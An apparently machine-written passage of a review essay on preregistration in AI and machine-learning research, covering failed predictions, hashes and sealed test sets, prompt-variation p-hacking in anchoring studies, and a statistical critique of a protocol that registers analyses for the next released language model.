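| Richards | At least 25% more holonomy | About 26% less | Theory, with the cause of the reversal unknown | Public repository and archive |
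| Cao and colleagues | Monitor misses at most 10% | 12% | Threshold | Dated files, with hashes in job logs |
| Cao and colleagues | Informed checks miss at least 30% | 6% | Theory of what Codex could do | Dated files, with hashes in job logs |
| Li and Sreedhar | Lost rules have the least support | Other rules had less | Theory or faulty counter | Tagged version in a public repository |
| Fukushima | Transition at 0.435 ± 0.03 | None seen | Wrong input and badly set criterion | Dated files and hashes in the author's repository |

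Blaming an auxiliary assumption is often a way to protect a favorite theory, but Fukushima's explanation is more convincing than most because it rests on separate measurements. Fukushima could replace one input, leave the others unchanged and see whether the predictions improved. Richards had no comparable measurement to separate the features' strength from their number, so the cause of the reversal remains open.

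### Testing the new explanation

An explanation that researchers choose after a prediction fails is exploratory, however well it fits, because they already know the result it has to match. Kumar's account of many weak features and Li and Sreedhar's simpler count are both still exploratory. To test either one, researchers have to derive a further prediction from it and check that prediction on data they did not use to form the explanation.

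The failed debates suggested that agents tend to agree with whatever a claim asserts, whether or not it is true. Two days after registering the original prediction, Fukushima registered what this explanation and two rivals implied for new debates. The rival explanations were that agents favor false content and that they follow what the model already believes. Fukushima rewrote the four false claims to deny what they had originally asserted. If agents follow the assertion, groups should now settle on the correct side. On average, 98 to 100 percent of agents ended on that side, compared with 0 to 43 percent for the original wording. Neither rival explanation had predicted this reversal.

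Fukushima also applied the corrected method to a second model, measuring each claim's starting value separately. The method correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima had registered the rule for choosing the claims but later recomputed the predictions with a revised procedure, so does not describe them as fully registered. The second model did not show the tendency to agree with assertions, so the explanation based on that tendency applies to the first model and not to language models in general. The transition near 0.435 has not been observed.

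Cao and colleagues changed their definition of failure twice in the report-writing task. Their first registered definition produced no failures, and their second produced 18, fewer than the 20 they needed. They chose a third after seeing these results, so their finding under it, that Codex's checks missed 89 percent of failures, was exploratory. They then registered the third definition and tested 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95 percent of 112 failures. The new test used the same environmental changes as before, so it confirms the result for new programs but not for new kinds of change.

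New data must differ from the old in whatever the explanation depends on. Li and Sreedhar plan to test the simpler count on another set of models, which they have trained but whose results they have not yet looked at. These models use the same text as before, so the count will give the same ratios, and the same rules will probably survive. Using different text, or rules they have not yet examined, would be a much more severe test.

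### What a hash proves

Three of the five studies rely on hashes or dated files in the researchers' own repositories, and Richards relies on a public repository and an archive. A hash can confirm that a plan is unchanged, but not when someone wrote it. If the date comes from a researcher's own computer, they could have changed the clock. A researcher could also hash ten plans with different predictions and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true.

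Git, the software that manages most such repositories, links a project's versions in a chain of hashes, so altering an old version changes every later hash. An outsider who already has a copy can detect the change, but before anyone else has one, the owner can rebuild the whole chain with any dates. Richards also put the project on Zenodo, an outside archive for research files, but the archived release contains both the plan and the results, so its date can't show which came first.

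Fukushima states that the timestamps and hashes are "local records, not a third-party registry". None of this suggests that anyone backdated a plan. A researcher who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to invent a main prediction that failed, so private records are more convincing for failures than for successes. This reasoning has limits, because a surprising reversal can also attract readers. An outside registry adds an independent date and may preserve plans whose results nobody publishes.

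A registry's date can't show that the researcher had not already seen the data, a problem that sealed test sets address. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, used them to study whether neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow organize their activations around physical quantities. In two of three studies, the program that loaded the test data opened it only if the named plan was in the repository and unmodified. Modgil also stored a hash of every trained model beforehand, so that no one could swap in a better model later. A fixed script then opened the data once. Modgil labeled every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. One method worked in three of five new training runs, but the plan required four, so Modgil reported only partial support.

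This kind of lock prevents accidental peeking and makes deliberate peeking harder. It can't stop determined cheating, because Modgil wrote both the lock and the simulator that produced the data. Li and Sreedhar's unread models have the same weakness, since outsiders have to trust that nobody has looked at them. An outsider can remove that doubt by holding the test data, as the organizers of the Stanford prediction competition did by never releasing the answers they had recorded.

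## Registering a study of a model that does not exist yet

Seeing the results before registering is especially easy with a released language model, because the model can answer within a minute. A researcher can run the experiment, adjust the prompt until the result looks right, and then register a plan for the version that worked.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, write that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She compares them to reviews of published studies, which researchers can also redo as often as they like and can now register in a widely endorsed registry called PROSPERO. Her reply explains why trying many versions is a problem, but it doesn't show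 that a registry can prevent this, since researchers can also try many versions cheaply before they register.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen, to demonstrate the problem. Researchers usually measure anchoring by showing some people a high number and others a low one. They then calculate an index by dividing the difference between the two groups' typical estimates by the difference between the numbers. If anchors of 100 and 200 lead to typical estimates of 130 and 170, the index is 40/100, or 0.4. Human studies usually find an index between 0.3 and 0.6.

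She tested nine models with three prompt framings, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 defensible versions. The index ranged from negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. By choosing the right versions, a researcher could report that three models from different companies all show human-like anchoring, or that models don't anchor at all.

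Some of the range is noise, so it doesn't measure how much the choices matter. Even if all 2,430 versions had the same true effect, the highest and lowest results would typically lie about 3.5 standard errors above and below it. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor. Her point holds either way, since a researcher who is free to choose can exploit noise as easily as real differences between prompts.

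Her proposed template requires researchers to specify the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. If a pilot might change the design, they have to describe the change in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90 percent. They also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and attest that they have not begun collecting data.

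Nobody can check either of those last two statements, and Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. She also suggests registering a whole set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results, and reporting all of them. This depends less on trust, because even someone who had peeked would have less freedom to select, though they could still choose a favorable set.

### Earlier attempts in machine learning

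In 2020 and 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops that reviewed proposed experiments before they were run. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, the organizers wanted to weaken the incentive to beat the best existing score and to stop research groups from unknowingly repeating each other's negative results. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage review. Authors first submitted a proposal of up to five pages without results, and reviewers judged the idea and the experimental design. If the proposal was accepted, the authors ran the experiments and submitted a full paper, and reviewers checked that the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to carry out the plan.

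PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 full papers. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, but dblp's bibliography page, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists only three full papers. The other seven projects may have failed, run late or appeared elsewhere. Their proposals are still public, so readers can see what the authors intended to test.

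Hofman and colleagues point out that registered reports like these require a supply of qualified reviewers. They designed a lighter procedure with two forms. Researchers complete the first before training a model, stating what they will predict, from which data, and how they will measure success. They complete the second before testing it, reporting the model's details, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

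Six doctoral students tried the forms in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Hofman and colleagues first gave them data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could explore the survey without learning which answers went with depression. (Someone piloting a prompt has to read the model's answers to see whether the prompt works, so they have no such protection unless they pilot it on different questions.) One student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would be better, but kept to the registered one.

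Afterwards, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing. Three described going back to the test data, although they had just used a procedure meant to discourage this. All but one student saw benefits in registering. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the forms lead to more accurate results, but it suggests that people won't learn from a form alone why they should use a test set only once.

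*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a longer protocol for organizations that test AI systems, including companies with no established procedure. Its six phases are goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register the plan after the third phase and add a final report after the sixth, explaining any departures from the plan. The record may be public or private.

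Carro and colleagues also address what they call covert "post-registration", or registering a study after running it. If an auditor or review committee requires even small changes to the plan, the evaluators' existing results will no longer match it. Required changes are a better safeguard than an attestation, but they work only if someone reviews the plan, and evaluators can rerun an experiment that takes little time or compute before registering again. Under the protocol, evaluators also run pilot tests after registration and can adjust the plan in response, so readers have to check whether a documented change came after an unwelcome pilot result.

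Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol by applying it to five existing studies and one hypothetical one. These examples show how to fill in the protocol, but they can't show whether using it would have changed the original results.

### Waiting for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to make peeking impossible. A researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It might name certain companies, set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify what to do if a model gives too many unusable answers.

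A reader can compare the public dates of the registration and the model's release. If the registration came first, the researcher could not have seen the results without early access to the model. Hashes and private repositories can't provide this assurance.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that a prompt which produces a false result on one model often fails to do so on the next. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Chatbots weren't widely available then, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food logs, which users of the app MyFitnessPal had kept on consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in 49 pairs. A researcher promoting a diet program would want the second day to be lower, but these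 users had followed no program.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt was neutral. Others asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, hinted at that answer, or described the diet program as promising. Some configurations changed the randomness of the output or put ten items into one prompt. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it reached a fixed threshold, then checked whether it also reached the threshold on the next model with usable answers.

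| | Peer reviews | Food logs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3% labeled "AI" | Second day chosen in 53% of pairs |
| Times a configuration reached it | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Failed to carry over in the registered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

Thomas and colleagues publicly posted their plan for the registered test on AsPredicted on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on March 31. Seven configurations had reached the threshold on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, but six of them did not reach it on Grok 4.20.

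Thomas and colleagues added GPT 5.4 after registering their list of earlier models. They write that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven cases came from GPT 5.4. Adding it did not make the result look better, because five configurations had reached the threshold on the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, and all five failed on Grok 4.20. More importantly, the registered items they list, such as the configurations and thresholds, do not include a carry-over rate that would have counted against the protocol. Their expectation came from earlier results rather than a theory of how models differ.

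### What fair coins would have done

Suppose a model ignored the food logs and chose at random, with equal probability, between the two days in each of the 100 pairs. It would have about a 31 percent chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times. If the next model also chose at random, it would have about a 69 percent chance of falling short of 53, whatever the first model had done. The protocol would then appear to stop 69 percent of manipulations when there had been none. The observed rate of 72.7 percent is close to that. In the registered test, random choices would produce at least five failures out of six about 40 percent of the time.

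The main problem is the threshold of 53 percent. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a result that high. Thomas and colleagues note that a significance test at the 5 percent level would require 59 percent, and say they chose the lower figure to make shifts of about 3 points detectable.

The models' own results provide a better comparison than coin tosses. Thomas and colleagues published the result for every model and configuration. A configuration reached 53 percent in 12 of 44 cases (27 percent) when it had done so on the previous model, and in 31 of 129 cases (24 percent) when it had not. Success on one model therefore barely helped predict success on the next.

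The prompts also don't seem to have changed the models' choices much. With the neutral prompt, models chose the second day 50.6 percent of the time on average. With the three prompts that most clearly favored the second day, the averages were 48.9, 49.4 and 50.7 percent. Most of these configurations may have had no effect to carry over.

Thomas and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds and concluded that the protocol works well unless the threshold is very low. The table shows some of these rates recalculated for the food logs, along with what fair coins would produce.

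| Threshold | Results that reached it | Failed on the next model | Expected from coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 86 | 41% | 54% |
| 53% | 44 | 73% | 69% |
| 55% | 19 | 84% | 82% |
| 59% | 2 | 100% | 96% |

A higher threshold makes the protocol look better, but it would do so even with pure noise, because a rarer result is less likely to occur twice. The sweep therefore can't distinguish manipulations that fail to transfer from chance results that fail to repeat. At 51 percent, results repeated more often than coin flips would, partly because seven models in a row slightly favored the second day under most prompts. At 59 percent, the level needed for significance, only two of 184 results qualified, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whereas coin flips would have produced about eight.

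The peer reviews support the claim more strongly, because the correct rate there is zero and random guessing is not a plausible explanation. Configurations that had reached 3 percent on one model reached it on the next in 26 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for those that had not. So some manipulations transferred, though most did not. But the margins were small. The one review configuration in the registered test went from four "AI" labels on GPT 5.4 to two on Grok 4.20.

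The reviews also show why the choice of eligible models matters. Putting ten reviews in one prompt led three consecutive Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to label up to 13 percent of them "AI", while OpenAI's models from the same months never exceeded 1 percent with such prompts. Four of the five successful manipulations carried over from one of these Claude models to the next, but none of Sonnet 4.6's three carried over to Opus 4.7. Thomas and colleagues found that at least half of manipulations failed to carry over even if researchers registered only one company's models, but they recommend including several companies.

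### What the protocol still offers

The best argument for the protocol is that committing to one configuration makes noise less likely to reach a threshold, however well manipulations transfer. Suppose a researcher tries all 11 configurations on a model whose answers are pure noise, and the results are independent. At least one will reach 53 percent about 98 percent of the time, and at least one will reach 59 percent about 39 percent of the time. A researcher who has committed to one configuration has a 4 percent chance of reaching 59 percent. For the same reason, waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan isn't enough. Thomas and colleagues report that four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that reached a threshold.

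Testing a new set of food logs would also expose a chance result, without the wait for a new model. But a researcher who already had those logs could have tested them before registering, which nobody can do with an unreleased model.

Preregistration offers little protection against a prompt that biases most models in the same direction. The false result will probably appear again, and registration will make it look more credible. In the food logs, prompts with worked examples may have had such a bias. They reached 53 percent on 8 of 17 models, and carried over in five of the eight cases. This pattern could still be luck. Two other configurations used the same neutral prompt and differed only in a setting that should have no effect when the model always picks its most probable token, yet one carried over in none of five cases and the other in five of seven.

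Using all 9,161 pairs in the full dataset would reduce the standard error to about half a percentage point. Researchers could then clearly detect a prompt that shifted answers by 3 points and check whether it also shifted the next model's answers.

Thomas and colleagues also considered more calculating researchers, who register the configuration with the highest result on the latest model or the one that has succeeded most often so far. At least 60 percent of these choices failed to carry over to the next model. A researcher could instead register many configurations privately and report only the one that succeeds. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations, and the OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, but a determined researcher could get around both measures by spreading the registrations over several accounts.

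A safeguard must also allow real effects to be detected. To check this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food logs so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95 percent of pairs. They detected these effects about as often with the next model as with a second run on the same model. This is reassuring for tasks that most models do well, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that only some of them can do.

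### When the next model is different in kind

The wait is short. Someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model, with a median of 10.3 days. The larger problem is that researchers can't choose which model arrives. Two of Google's models produced no usable results on the food logs, and GPT 5.5 produced them for only 7 of the 11 configurations. Under the registered plan, researchers would exclude any model with more than half of its answers invalid and move on to the next.

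A model that answers properly may still differ in ways that matter. In both tasks, the researcher uses the model as a measuring instrument. Whether a person wrote a review doesn't depend on which model reads it, so a sound method should give similar results on any capable model. If the finding disappears on the next model, readers have good reason to doubt it.

In a study of the models themselves, such as Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, a failure is harder to interpret. GPT 5.4 might anchor even if Grok 4.20 does not, so a negative result on Grok would refute the claim that language models in general anchor, but not the claim about GPT 5.4. To test the narrower claim, the researcher could register new questions for GPT 5.4, preferably ones that someone else writes and keeps secret until the plan is public.

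A theory can reduce this ambiguity by specifying how the result should change from one model to another. Registered scaling forecasts do this when they give a different expected score for each amount of compute. A theory of anchoring might predict that the effect shrinks as a model becomes more certain of the correct answer. The researcher could register that relationship now, measure the next model's certainty on questions without anchors, and calculate how large the effect should be before testing the model with anchors. If the model was certain enough of the answers, finding no anchoring could then support the theory.
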